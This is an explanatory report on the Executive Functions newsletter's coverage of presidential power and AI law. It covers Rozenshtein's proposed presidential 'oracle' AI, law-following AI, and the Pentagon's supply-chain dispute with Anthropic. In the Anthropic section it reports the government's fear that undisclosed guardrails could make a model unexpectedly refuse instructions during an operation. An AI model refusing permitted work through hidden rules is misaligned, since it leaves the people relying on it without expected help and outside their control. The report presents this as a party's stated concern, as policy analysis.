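# Executive Functions, the newsletter of Jack Goldsmith and Bob Bauer, and its coverage of AI law

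## What the newsletter is and how it covers presidential power

Executive Functions is a Substack newsletter about the powers of the American presidency, published since late 2024. Two law professors run it: Bob Bauer of New York University, who was White House Counsel to President Barack Obama, and Jack Goldsmith of Harvard, who headed the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel under President George W. Bush. Most posts are about what Donald Trump's second administration is doing with executive orders, firings, prosecutions, military force and elections. The newsletter occasionally covers artificial intelligence, usually when one of the editors has invited a guest to discuss it.

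Executive Functions is a joint project of Bauer and Goldsmith, though Goldsmith conducted all but one of its AI interviews. *About Executive Functions* describes it as a joint project, and RCLS, New York University's center on law and security, calls it Bauer's "coauthored Substack." Between October 9 and November 17, 2026, the newsletter published twelve essays and conversations, of which each editor signed five alone and they signed two together. The editors also differ in their politics. Bauer served as President Joe Biden's personal attorney, while Goldsmith is a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank.

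Two pieces of evidence place the newsletter's start in late 2024. Before Trump's second term began, Bauer and Goldsmith wrote in *Welcome to Executive Functions* about his "pledges" to test the laws governing the presidency. *In the Media*, the newsletter's log of its editors' press appearances, begins on December 20, 2024. The editors originally planned to publish one essay every Monday, respond to breaking news when they could, and perhaps add a podcast and a weekly digest later.

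The newsletter has since expanded. The weekly essays continue, though no longer only on Mondays. The podcast, Executive Functions Chat, had reached 72 episodes by early November 2026. Recent episodes run about twenty to forty minutes, and edited transcripts go out as posts. In some episodes the editors discuss something one of them has just written, and in others one of them interviews a guest. The digest became the Roundup, a brief, opt-in daily summary of news and other people's commentary on executive power. Readers need to distinguish these formats because a Roundup item is someone else's reporting or opinion, and a guest's claim on the podcast is the guest's own, even when the host doesn't challenge it.

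Everything in the newsletter is free to read. Readers can support it with a paid subscription, which funds administrative and editorial help; the editors take no pay. The staff includes five law students from Harvard and Georgetown and an executive editor, Tia Sewell, formerly an associate editor at the national security law site Lawfare.

The editors' starting point comes from their 2020 book, *After Trump: Reconstructing the Presidency*. They hold that American democracy needs a powerful presidency, and that such a presidency works best inside what the historian Arthur Schlesinger Jr. called "an equally strong system of accountability." They keep asking who can check a president and whether anyone is doing it, but they have no general objection to presidents doing a lot.

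By 2026 their answer had become bleak. At a public talk on May 20, Goldsmith said that the checks inside the executive branch had gone and that Congress was "basically out of commission," according to Dartmouth's *Former White House Lawyers Warn About Executive Abuses*. That left the courts, which he thought could not solve every problem. One reason is that an illegal order can frighten a law firm or a university into complying before a judge strikes it down, so the administration gets much of what it wanted even if it loses the case.

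### How the editors judge an executive order

An executive order is a written directive from the president to federal agencies. It has force only to the extent that the president already has the power to issue it, either from Article II of the Constitution, which creates the presidency, or from a statute in which Congress handed over some authority. Orders that tell an agency how to use discretion Congress gave it are routine, but an order to disregard what Congress required needs a much stronger justification.

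The same limit applies to an order's effect on the states. Valid federal law displaces state law that conflicts with it, which lawyers call preemption. A statute can preempt state law, and so can a regulation or an order that rests on power Congress delegated. An order that only states the president's opposition to a state law does not displace it.

A different idea, the unitary executive, concerns who controls the federal agencies. As Goldsmith and a guest, the University of Minnesota law professor Alan Rozenshtein, described it in *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* in December 2025, the powers in Article II belong to the president personally, so the president must be able to direct the officials who use them and fire those who refuse. This control within the executive branch does not by itself give the branch any new power over Congress, the courts or the states, though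 people often conflate the two when arguing about presidential power.

The Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) is the Justice Department office that tells the rest of the executive branch what the law allows. *The Trump Executive Orders as "Radical Constitutionalism"*, which Goldsmith and Bauer published on February 3, 2025, two weeks into the new term, is about OLC's role in executive orders and best shows the editors' method. They started with the paperwork to find out why so many of the new orders seemed to conflict with existing law.

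President Kennedy's Executive Order 11030 still sets the procedure for issuing executive orders. The agency that wants a new order sends a draft to the director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), with a letter explaining its purpose and how it fits with existing laws. If the director approves, the draft goes to the attorney general, who must review its "form and legality" and has delegated that job to OLC. Career lawyers there check the facts and the law but don't write a full legal opinion on each draft. On anything of substance, they usually go back and forth with the drafters. The order goes to the Federal Register for publication only after this review.

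Goldsmith and Bauer thought the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) was being bypassed, and gave four reasons. Several executive orders had legal problems that OLC would normally have caught, and the one restricting birthright citizenship contradicted an OLC opinion. Russell Vought, then Trump's nominee to run the Office of Management and Budget, had spoken of building a "shadow" OLC that would help the president get around legal objections. The transition team, according to *The New York Times*, had vetted its orders with outside lawyers instead of the Justice Department. And when a reporter asked who had advised that agencies could decline to spend money Congress had appropriated, the press secretary named the White House Counsel's Office but not the Justice Department.

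This evidence is circumstantial, since the editors infer a bad process from bad orders. They also conceded that Article II lets a president take legal advice from whomever he likes, which weakens the procedural complaint. Bypassing OLC would breach Kennedy's order and the matching regulation without making the resulting order unconstitutional. Missing review is a warning sign, but the order's legal authority still has to be examined separately.

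The newsletter's coverage of TikTok distinguishes between delaying enforcement of a law and declaring that no one has violated it. Congress had banned the app, and the Supreme Court had unanimously upheld the ban. Trump then told the attorney general not to enforce it for 75 days and to inform the companies involved that they had not violated the statute and faced no liability. Presidents have long had some discretion over when to enforce a law. Announcing that a law in force has not been broken is a much larger claim, and the editors judged it close to defying the Court. Goldsmith made the distinction again that July, in a comment recorded in Executive Functions' press log. He said recent presidents had pushed enforcement discretion hard but had not suspended a law entirely or granted immunity for future violations.

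More broadly, the essay argued that the orders might be part of what Vought had called "radical constitutionalism," rather than blunders or ordinary test cases meant to persuade judges to change the law. Vought had used the term in a 2022 essay urging the right to throw off two centuries of precedent that he thought had developed wrongly. On this reading, the administration was daring the Supreme Court to rule against it. The editors admitted that they were speculating from the views of one influential adviser, and the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, fairly described the result as "an informed guess."

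The claim about OLC needs some revision in light of later events. Goldsmith's February 2026 piece *The Decaying Legal Culture in the Defense Department* describes OLC opinions that approved the military's strikes on alleged drug boats, reportedly by relying on Trump's own determination that the country was in an armed conflict with the cartels. OLC was involved in that case but did not provide an independent check, which for the editors' purposes is much the same as not being involved.

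### The recurring subjects

The newsletter's writing on war powers is less certain than its tone elsewhere might suggest. After the American attack on Iran on June 21, 2025, Goldsmith wrote that he could not say whether it was constitutional, because "the constitutional law of war powers is inscrutable." On July 24, 2026, he discussed the political side of the problem, including congressional retreat, in a conversation on presidential war powers with Jeh Johnson, a former secretary of homeland security.

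The theory of the unitary executive has mattered most in practice for the removal of officials. Congress has long made some agencies partly independent by limiting the president's power to fire their heads. In *Slaughter*, the Supreme Court sided with the unitary theory but made an exception for the Federal Reserve. On October 23, 2026, according to the summary in *Executive Functions Chat*, Goldsmith interviewed Caleb Nelson, a University of Virginia law professor whose working paper on the subject is titled "Against the Dictatorial Presidency." Nelson thought the decision was especially dangerous for the civil service, and he complained that the justices had weighed practical consequences for the Fed but ignored them elsewhere.

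The newsletter regularly covers politically motivated prosecution, often on narrow legal grounds. On October 27, 2026, Goldsmith argued that the Justice Department's third attempt to prosecute the former FBI director James Comey came too late under the statute of limitations. That month he also criticized a Democrat, Senator Elissa Slotkin, for saying that holding Trump's enablers to account would send a "deterrence message" to graduates thinking of working for the administration. He called her remarks imprudent and the outrage from Trump's side hypocritical. When the two editors discussed it on October 21, Bauer questioned whether a congressional investigation is really the same kind of thing as turning prosecutors on one's enemies. He also asked whether the most lawless conduct would go unanswered if everyone feared retaliation. The editors had promised readers this kind of disagreement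 at the start.

Bauer writes most of the newsletter's election coverage. Before the 2026 midterms, the editors described in Executive Functions' *Trump and the Midterms* how the administration might try to influence the vote, including by sending troops or immigration officers to polling places. On November 5, Bauer explained why the effort had failed. He wrote that the administration had relied on a "constitutionally doomed" theory of presidential power over federal elections and on weak claims about noncitizens voting. Courts repeatedly ruled against it, and local officials in red and blue states ran the election much as they always do. *Behind a Bipartisan Bid to Protect Election Integrity*, from Harvard's Ash Center, reported that Bauer and the Republican lawyer Ben Ginsberg had launched a project to defend these state and local officials and fight proposed federal voting restrictions.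 Bauer therefore has inside knowledge of the subject and some reason to portray the officials favorably.

Nearly all of this coverage touches on the weakness of Congress, and on November 17, 2026, Goldsmith devoted a post to it. Trump had nominated Eric Ueland, Vought's deputy, to a fifteen-year term as comptroller general, the head of Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office. Goldsmith worried that a president's ally could hamstring one of the few bodies that investigate the executive on Congress's behalf, long after that president had left office.

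### The posts on AI

AI entered this mix in December 2025. By August 2026 Goldsmith was introducing a guest as the latest in "a series of chats" about how the government should handle the technology. The main posts so far are these:

- **December 9, 2025, conversation.** Goldsmith and Rozenshtein on whether AI could give presidents real control of the bureaucracy.
- **February 2026, essay.** Goldsmith's piece on the Defense Department, with a short passage on the Pentagon's use of AI.
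- **May 1, 2026, conversation.** Goldsmith's *The Many Challenges of AI Safety*, with the writer Sebastian Mallaby, on AI companies, Washington and China.
- **Spring or summer 2026, conversation.** Goldsmith's *The God Test*, with the writer Robert Wright, on AI risk and international cooperation.
- **August 31, 2026, conversation.** Goldsmith's *Elizabeth Sherwood-Randall on Bioweapons in the Age of AI*, with President Biden's former homeland security adviser.
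- **October 9, 2026, conversation.** Bauer and the Stanford law professor Nate Persily on AI and elections.
- **October 12, 2026, conversation.** Goldsmith and the historian Catherine Grace Katz on the 1925 American ban on helium exports as a precedent for controlling AI.

The Roundup also occasionally includes AI news. None of the main posts is an essay entirely about AI, so readers have to gather the editors' own views from their questions and asides.

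Of the conversations, Bauer's with Persily is the closest to the newsletter's usual subjects. Persily thinks the greater danger of AI in elections may be that voters stop believing things that are true. Most public worry has been about deepfakes, realistic fabricated images or recordings that might trick voters. The conversation's title refers to the "liar's dividend," which the Atlantic Council (2024) explained as the chance that widespread fear of fakes gives public figures to dismiss real evidence of bad behavior as AI-generated. During the 2024 campaign, a viral claim held that photographs of a crowd greeting Kamala Harris were fakes, although thousands of people had seen the crowd in person.

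Persily had already made a version of this argument in *Misunderstanding AI's Democracy Problem* (2025), which acknowledged thousands of deepfakes about the American presidential election but concluded that the panic over AI had done democracy more harm than the images had. This makes it hard to warn the public, because each warning about fakes also gives people a reason to doubt real footage. A month before the conversation with Bauer, Persily said more cautiously in Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026) that Americans were already losing faith in elite institutions to tell them what is true, and that AI "exacerbates that trend." On that account, AI is one cause among several, and its share would be hard to measure. The smooth running of the November midterms doesn't settle the matter, because Bauer's evidence concerned courts and election officials doing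 their jobs, and many voters can still refuse to believe the result of a well-run election.

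## Whether AI will let presidents control the federal bureaucracy

Legal arguments about the unitary executive are mostly about whom the president may fire. In December 2025, Goldsmith and Alan Rozenshtein discussed the more practical question of whether a president who can fire any agency head can also get the agency's staff to do what he wants. Rozenshtein thinks no president has managed this so far, but that AI could change that within three to five years.

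The argument comes from a lecture he had given that October at the University of Toledo. Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, described five ways in which AI could concentrate power in the White House:

- AI-enabled attacks on targets such as the power grid could keep the country in a near-permanent emergency, and courts usually defer to presidents in emergencies.
- Automated surveillance could let agencies punish every violation of a law, including the minor ones they now ignore for lack of staff.
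- The government could flood the public with personalized messages, since the First Amendment does not restrict the government's own speech.
- Military and intelligence agencies could act on the output of AI systems that nobody can explain, behind secrecy rules that already keep Congress and the courts from seeing much.
- AI could apply the president's preferences to decisions throughout the executive branch.

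Unlike the other items on the list, which add new powers, control of the bureaucracy changes who decides how agencies use their existing ones. Goldsmith spent the conversation on this topic.

### The presidential oracle

Rozenshtein starts with the size of the government, which has about three million civilian employees in some 400 agencies. Firing an agency head replaces only one person, and career officials further down can still delay or misread their instructions. Many never learn what the president wants. Harry Truman predicted in 1952 that Dwight Eisenhower, used to the Army, would sit in the Oval Office giving orders "and nothing will happen." Rozenshtein, once a junior lawyer in the Justice Department's National Security Division, sees this as a management problem that a court ruling on removal can't fix.

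Most decisions never reach the president. Officials from different offices write a memo, settle what they can at their own level and pass the rest up, eventually to committees of deputies and cabinet secretaries. Rozenshtein estimates that even a president who loves policy detail can pay attention to only 20 or 30 major issues.

AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer rather than only answering questions, might remove this limit. Running the executive branch largely means writing memos, sending emails and organizing meetings, so agents that could do this work could supervise many people at once. Rozenshtein told Goldsmith that agents at the time could work for perhaps fifteen minutes, while the scheme needed them to plan over days, weeks or months. By late 2026 agents had come part of the way, often finishing software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

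Rozenshtein called the system he had in mind an "oracle." Its developers would train a model on the president's public record, including speeches, executive orders and social media posts, giving more weight to recent material. Officials would have to clear a policy with the oracle before adopting it. White House staff would regularly take a sample of its decisions to the president and use his reactions to correct the model. In the lecture, Rozenshtein gave the example of an environmental rule on wetlands permits. The model could check the rule against the president's energy policy, even if the president had never thought about wetlands. Here its answer would be a guess at an opinion the president hasn't formed, and nobody would check that guess unless the decision fell in the sample.

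Rozenshtein estimated that around 99 percent of the executive branch's actions, by number, are rulings on individual cases, such as benefit claims and immigration applications, rather than policymaking. His example was a model that scores every asylum application. Suppose the scores run from 0 to 100 and the agency grants asylum above a cutoff. Raising the cutoff from 50 to 80 would deny asylum to an applicant who scored 60, even though the evidence and the model hadn't changed. A Trump White House could set the cutoff so high that no one gets asylum, and a President Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez could set it low enough to approve almost everyone. This system would be much easier to build than the oracle because it requires control of one number rather than a model of the president's mind.

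The closest real example, DOGE, is weaker evidence than Rozenshtein's lecture suggests. He told the Toledo audience that DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting team, had used Meta's Llama 2 model to classify federal employees' replies to a mass email about resigning. He said it had then used AI to judge whether the weekly accomplishments employees listed were critical to their agency's mission. He was more careful with Goldsmith, saying that he was relying on press reports and did not know how far the work had got. He also called DOGE "a sort of shambles." Sorting emails is also very different from deciding cases. Goldsmith found DOGE more interesting as a way of organizing control, in which a White House team goes into an agency, extracts information and sends back orders, much of which AI could automate.

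### Goldsmith's objections

Goldsmith doubted that a model could learn the president's wishes well enough to act on them. He cited the September 2, 2025 attack on an alleged drug boat, part of the campaign off Venezuela. A special operations commander ordered a second strike during the attack, and Trump later said he would not have wanted one. Goldsmith asked why an AI trained on Trump's record would have represented him better than the commander and the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, who had planned the operation together.

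Rozenshtein admitted that Trump's preferences are unstable. He guessed that Trump would have wanted the second strike as long as it caused him no trouble, which no human or AI could have known in advance. He then narrowed his claim. The president's aides already work hard to anticipate him in prominent cases like this one, so AI would add most in obscure cases where nobody is trying, and there it only has to do better than the present arrangement.

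That concession is reasonable, but the example weakens the argument more than he allowed. Even in hindsight, Rozenshtein and Trump disagree about what Trump wanted. The oracle depends on the president's reactions to past decisions, and if those reactions depend on how the public received each decision, the model will mostly learn to predict bad publicity.

Goldsmith also worried about the effect on deliberation, since presidents learn new things when agencies argue with each other. Rozenshtein replied that he didn't know whether the executive branch needs human deliberation. He said people keep naming things that AI will never do, and it does them soon afterward. That answers doubts about AI's ability, but Goldsmith's concern applies even to a very capable system, because a system designed to match the president's existing views is unlikely to change them.

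Goldsmith suggested using several oracles at different levels instead of one, with people still involved. A well-informed president might prefer a system trained on a trusted secretary of state or defense, and that secretary might rely on one trained on an expert lower down. Goldsmith thought this would give the president more control than a single oracle would, and Rozenshtein agreed. But the design assumes that the president trusts the secretary's judgment, and the single oracle was supposed to make that kind of delegation unnecessary.

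The same design would help with another of Goldsmith's objections, that the scheme assumes away the alignment problem, the difficulty of getting AI systems to reliably do what people intend. Rozenshtein said he was assuming only that AI would be better aligned with the president than three million employees are. He drew a comparison to self-driving cars, where the useful question is whether they crash less than people do. But employees make many different mistakes, whereas one model used across the government could make the same mistake everywhere. Several systems trained on different people would at least be less likely to share the same flaws.

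Finally, Goldsmith questioned whether the federal government is competent enough to build any of this in three to five years. Rozenshtein largely conceded the point about the full version, and said that AI enthusiasts, himself included, tend to forget practical obstacles. He expected the first uses to be in self-contained decisions such as asylum, where he thought a scoring model "would not be rocket science."

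By then Goldsmith and Rozenshtein more or less agreed. Goldsmith had "no doubt" that AI would let the White House extract and analyze more information from the agencies, and he thought it would probably make giving orders more efficient too. He saw this as continuing a trend, dating from Franklin Roosevelt, of presidents pulling decisions into the White House. Rozenshtein was happy to call AI the next step after the telegraph, which let Abraham Lincoln direct battles from Washington, though his generals could still ignore him. He said that for people who study executive power, even a presidency 10 percent more powerful would matter a great deal. In the lecture, he had predicted a "structural transformation" rather than incremental growth. The incremental claim is much easier to defend, and it doesn't depend on the oracle working.

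### Whether tighter control would be bad, and law-following AI

Goldsmith asked why any of this should worry people, given that voters elect the president and not the bureaucracy. Presidents since Thomas Jefferson have tried to impose their will on the bureaucracy. In response, Rozenshtein suggested imagining the same power in the hands of the other party. He called the question a special case of whether one likes dictatorship. Goldsmith rejected that word, saying this is just "the unitary executive on steroids" if the president is elected and the AI obeys the law.

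Rozenshtein conceded that the dispute then depends on what one thinks democracy is. People who believe the president best expresses what voters want, as the only official besides the vice president elected by the whole nation, should welcome tighter control, even if policy swings widely between administrations. People who think a balance between the president, Congress and career officials better reflects what the public wants should not welcome it. Goldsmith was testing the argument and didn't commit himself. In the lecture, Rozenshtein clearly favored the balance and suggested that slow, independent-minded agencies may be part of what protects the country from tyranny.

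Goldsmith's defense of the elected president relies heavily on the AI obeying the law. Researchers have proposed "law-following AI," which would be trained to refuse unlawful actions much as chatbots already refuse some harmful requests. If a statute required an agency to pay a claim and the agency ordered the system to reject it, the system would refuse.

Law-following AI remains an unsolved engineering problem because nobody knows how to teach a model what following the law means. A rule like a filing deadline is easy to teach. But Goldsmith could not say whether the 2025 attack on Iran was constitutional, and it isn't obvious what a law-following model should have done if asked to help plan it. Somebody has to choose whose interpretation of the law the model will use. If the president's own lawyers choose, the model may do little to constrain the president.

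Congress could try to choose instead, but a president can veto the bill, interpret it narrowly or classify the systems it covers. Congress may also lack the power. A president's lawyers could argue from unitary executive theory that Congress can't make his software refuse his orders. Rozenshtein called the constitutional questions open, and in his lecture he urged courts to hold that Article II lets Congress regulate the executive branch's AI. That would be easier if they also took a narrower view of the unitary executive.

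### Trump v. Slaughter and the civil service

The Supreme Court has since ruled the other way. It heard *Trump v. Slaughter* on the morning Goldsmith and Rozenshtein recorded their conversation, and Rozenshtein correctly predicted the result. On June 29, 2026, a majority of six justices struck down the law that protected members of the Federal Trade Commission from being fired without cause. The Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that had let Congress protect the heads of such commissions. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* concluded that similar protections probably fall at other commissions that bring lawsuits, issue binding rules and decide cases.

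So the president now has the power over agency heads that Rozenshtein took as his starting point. It is less clear whether the ruling also covers the millions of people below them. Bednar (2026) explained in *Slaughter's Silence* that the Court has traditionally sorted officials into three groups. Principal officers run agencies, inferior officers have significant authority but work under a principal officer's supervision, and employees have lesser responsibilities. The Civil Service Reform Act lets agencies fire most inferior officers and employees only for reasons that promote "the efficiency of the service." Chief Justice John Roberts mostly avoided these categories and wrote that the president may remove "subordinates" who exercise his power. He also wrote that the Court was not ruling on officials who were not before it.

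Goldsmith discussed the gap that week with Saikrishna Prakash, a law professor at the University of Virginia, in *Sai Prakash on Slaughter and Cook*. Earlier opinions had named inferior officers as an exception to the president's removal power, and Prakash thought Roberts had left the exception out to prepare for a broader ruling later. Goldsmith disagreed, noting that Roberts had expressly declined to define the limits of executive power and that Justice Neil Gorsuch, who joined the majority, described the holding as covering principal officers. Roberts had also lavishly praised *Myers*, a 1926 decision that accepted limits on firing lower officials. But Goldsmith added that if Prakash's broad reading was correct, he could not see how civil servants would be exempt, since many of them exercise the same kinds of power. Prakash was less sure, because the Constitution mentions officers but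 never employees.

Bednar, who is researching AI and presidential control with Rozenshtein, thinks the narrow reading is the sound one but expects the administration to use the broad one. He says the Court left open, among other questions, whether a president may now fire a Social Security clerk for denying a disability claim. The oracle would matter most at that level of government.

Caleb Nelson, whose October conversation with Goldsmith focused on the danger to the civil service, is a prominent originalist, not one of the theory's usual opponents. In *Caleb Nelson on Slaughter and the "Dictatorial Presidency"*, Goldsmith (2026) drew out Nelson's complaints that this was an "extraordinarily dangerous time" to overturn precedent in the president's favor and that Roberts's history of the First Congress was wrong. Nelson also thought politics had helped the theory gain support, because Republicans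 in the 1980s expected to win the presidency often and Congress rarely, and so had reason to like a doctrine that moved power from Congress to the president.

Nelson's paper also matters for AI, though it is not about AI. According to its abstract, reproduced in *Nelson on the Dictatorial Presidency* (Solum 2026), supporters of the theory believe that the president must be able to control "every individual exercise of authority" by executive officers. Rozenshtein's oracle is an attempt to achieve that control in practice. Nelson objects that the theory gives too little weight to the Necessary and Proper Clause, which lets Congress pass laws for carrying executive power into effect. If he is right, Congress has a stronger claim to protect civil servants, and probably to require law-following AI too.

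Lower courts are already dealing with the civil service question. On June 3, before *Slaughter*, Trump signed an order that put some 8,000 senior civil servants in a category of employees whom agencies can fire for any reason (Hsu, 2026, *Trump strips job protections from 8,000 federal workers*). In October, in a case over the firing of Maurene Comey, a prosecutor and the daughter of the former FBI director, federal judge Jesse Furman rejected the argument that the Civil Service Reform Act usurps presidential power. He wrote that accepting it would "unsettle the very equilibrium" of the constitutional system (Wagner, 2026, *Judge*). Chuzi (2026), who represents fired employees, argued in *Article II firings don't erase federal employees' civil service protections* that this ruling and another, *Comans*, should help other career workers who received similar termination letters. Neither decision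 settles the matter nationally. A bigger test is *Jackler*, a case about fired immigration judges. In September, Candela (2026) wrote in *Career Civil Servants Are Being Fired for Any Reason or No Reason* that the full federal appeals court for such disputes would soon hear it.

Even with these protections, an employee could normally be fired for refusing a lawful instruction to consult an oracle. The protections matter more for an employee who reports that the oracle's answer is illegal or mistaken. Fear of retaliation may already be keeping such employees quiet. Bednar cites a recent survey in which only 22.5 percent of federal employees felt confident they could report a suspected violation of law without retaliation. In a similar 2024 survey, 72 percent said they could do so without fear. He blames federal employees' low morale on the administration's wider campaign against the civil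 service and thinks *Slaughter* adds to their insecurity.

Bednar also argues that presidents achieve more through a capable workforce than through tight control. If so, a White House that drove out experienced staff and put an oracle over the rest might get agencies that obey but can't do much, unless AI could also do the work.

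## Federal power over AI developers and state AI laws

Goldsmith assumed that the AI would obey the law when he defended tighter presidential control in December 2025. Two months later, in his Executive Functions essay on the Defense Department's legal culture, he gave reasons to distrust the department's account of what the law allows. Axios had reported that the Pentagon wanted to use the leading AI companies' tools for "all lawful purposes," including weapons development, intelligence collection and battlefield operations. Goldsmith called the administration's use of AI "a scary prospect" and advised skepticism about any claim by the administration that it was using these tools lawfully.

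Goldsmith's reasons begin with Article II, which gives the president the final say within the executive branch on what the law means. Earlier presidents left most legal interpretation to government lawyers and, with brief exceptions, accepted that those lawyers would sometimes block what they wanted. He argued that Trump's administration had rejected that arrangement. It gave senior legal jobs to people who would approve whatever the president asked for, and barred employees from taking legal positions that contradicted his or the attorney general's. It also fired, threatened or sidelined lawyers who disagreed.

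Hegseth did much the same inside the Pentagon. He fired the top uniformed lawyers of the Army and the Air Force, describing them as potential "roadblocks" to a commander in chief's orders. Most of the career deputies to the department's general counsel left, and political appointees, who are easy to fire, replaced at least some of them. The top lawyer at Southern Command, which oversees forces in the Caribbean, reportedly raised concerns about the boat strikes, but more senior officials overruled them. Goldsmith also noted that OLC's memo on the strikes reportedly had a long section on defenses that officials and troops could use if prosecuted. He thought OLC would not have needed to write it unless its client was seriously worried about the legality of the strikes.

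Goldsmith did not expect the courts to help, because he considered these matters beyond judicial review. That left Congress, but the Senate had confirmed Hegseth's new top military lawyers by voice vote without hearings.

On this account, a promise to use AI only for lawful purposes restrains the Pentagon very little. Suppose a statute seems to bar the military from using AI to profile Americans with commercially available location data. If the president decides that the statute doesn't apply, government lawyers have to accept his reading, and the profiling becomes a "lawful purpose." Goldsmith identified no illegal use of AI, however, and was inferring from the boat strikes and the firings. He also believed that many career lawyers were still working to keep operations legal wherever they had discretion.

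### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Goldsmith published the essay before February 27, 2026, when Hegseth declared Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, a supply-chain risk. This designation is a federal finding that a supplier endangers the security of government systems, and it can exclude the supplier from contracts. The essay criticized the contract language at the center of the dispute, but it was not a response to the designation.

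According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, Anthropic insisted that the government agree to keep two restrictions on the military's use of Claude, which barred its use in fully autonomous lethal weapons and in mass surveillance of Americans. The company maintained that Claude was not ready to be used safely for either purpose. The department, which now calls itself the Department of War, replied that it must decide what its AI tools can safely do. The conflict had been building since January, when Hegseth directed that all the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use," as Lawfare reported. Before settling on the designation, he threatened to force Anthropic to cooperate under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the president direct private industry for national defense.

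The government's position is somewhat persuasive. Armies don't usually let a manufacturer approve how they use a weapon, and voters didn't elect Anthropic's executives. *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (Parloff, 2026), a diary of a July hearing in the case, reports that the government also distrusted the company and feared it might build undisclosed guardrails into its models. A model that unexpectedly refused an instruction during an operation could get soldiers killed. But the department could have dealt with that risk by buying from another company. It also planned to keep using Anthropic's services for a six-month transition, which is hard to reconcile with an urgent security threat, although replacing the software would have taken time.

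Hegseth relied on two statutes, which Anthropic (2026) distinguished in a brief to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. The first, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, covers the Defense Department's own purchasing. The second, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of a supply-chain law for federal agencies generally. Anthropic challenged the designation under the first statute in a federal trial court in California and the designation under the second in the D.C. Circuit, and the two courts disagreed.

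Judge Rita Lin in California granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction in March and ruled for it in a final judgment on August 27. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its criticism, and had acted without giving it due process. She also held that Hegseth had violated the statute and acted arbitrarily. Nobody disputed that the department could choose its own AI vendor. But Lin considered it illegal for Trump to tell federal agencies in general to stop working with Anthropic, and for Hegseth to tell military contractors to stop doing business with it.

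The D.C. Circuit was more deferential to the government. On April 8, three judges refused to suspend the designation while the case continued, in an order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The United States was at war with Iran by then. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of courts managing how the military obtains vital AI in wartime. On September 25, the court ruled 2-1 for the government. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Hegseth had stayed within his authority under the statute and the Constitution.

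Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported that the appeals court majority had accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk ("Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld," November 2026). On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (The Next Web, "Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case," October 2026). The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

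This litigation only partly undercuts Goldsmith's claim that courts cannot help. Anthropic could sue because the government had punished it, and a judge ruled that the punishment was illegal. Neither court had to decide whether any particular military use of Claude was lawful, which was the question that worried Goldsmith. The president can reinterpret "lawful" for everyone who works for him, but a contract restriction, such as a ban on mass surveillance, gives a party outside the executive branch grounds to object. The Pentagon replies that a private company should not have that power.

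The Executive Functions Roundup reported in March that Anthropic had sued, and later issues covered Lin's injunction, the D.C. Circuit's refusal to suspend the designation and Lin's August ruling. The March issue also included a Just Security commentary in which Harold Hongju Koh, a former State Department legal adviser, and three coauthors argued that the Pentagon had distorted a statute to "mete out constitutionally forbidden punishment." It also linked to a *Wall Street Journal* report that the military was using AI in Iran to gather intelligence, select targets and assess damage.

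The case led Executive Functions to give AI slightly more attention. On February 2, its *EF Roundup Library*, an index of recurring stories, had no heading for AI. By late March, the Roundup was referring readers to the library for background on Anthropic. But none of the twelve essays and conversations the newsletter published between October 9 and November 17 was about the case, even though Anthropic had just asked for a rehearing.

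### Goldsmith's prediction of federal control

The newsletter's fullest discussion of relations between the federal government and the AI companies is Goldsmith's May 1, 2026 conversation with Sebastian Mallaby, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations and biographer of Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Mallaby recalled that the companies had cooperated with the Biden administration and put up little resistance when officials raised regulation. Trump took regulation off the agenda in 2025, but it returned in 2026 because of the Pentagon dispute and Mythos, an Anthropic model so good at finding ways to attack software that the company released it only to a restricted list of users. By May, the administration was calling Anthropic a security risk while inviting its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to the White House to discuss Mythos.

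Goldsmith doubted that the companies had ever really wanted regulation. He suggested that asking for it is useful because a company can later point out that it asked and the government did nothing. Mallaby thought that some executives were insincere but that others wanted both safety and victory in the race, and that competition had strengthened their desire to win.

Goldsmith then predicted that the government would take control of the technology. Setting legality aside, he thought this "inevitable," given the dangers of advanced AI, its importance in competition with China and the fact that private companies hold it. He first spoke of the government "owning" AI, but agreed that "control" was the better word when Mallaby pointed out that regulation might be enough. The government could control a model without taking over the company or its software, for instance by requiring approval before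 release. Goldsmith said he didn't know what the mechanism or institution would look like.

Mallaby thought the prediction was broadly true and said the previous few weeks had already tested it. The administration had favored acceleration but turned "on a dime" once Mythos appeared able to damage the internet and the banks. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had reportedly suggested something like requisitioning the technology. Goldsmith attributed the reversal partly to China, but Mallaby thought fear of domestic chaos mattered more, because criminals could empty bank accounts without China's help. Goldsmith replied that both mattered, since China could also steal or use such tools. Neither had direct evidence of the officials' motives, and either concern could explain why officials worried about the model.

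Near the end, Goldsmith raised the opposite worry, about what the government might do with such systems. His examples were supercharged surveillance and a version of Rozenshtein's oracle, in which everyone in government takes immediate directions from a "presidential AI." Mallaby agreed that AI tends to centralize power, and the possibility that the government might demand exclusive access to the most powerful models disturbed him. He also cited Amodei's argument that the law had not caught up with what AI lets a government do, a concern Goldsmith said he shared.

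Goldsmith's prediction of federal control is compatible with his distrust of the administration, because he can expect control without recommending it. The two are still in tension, because the dangers that make him expect control are also good reasons to want some, and the February essay explains why he would not trust the administration that would exercise it.

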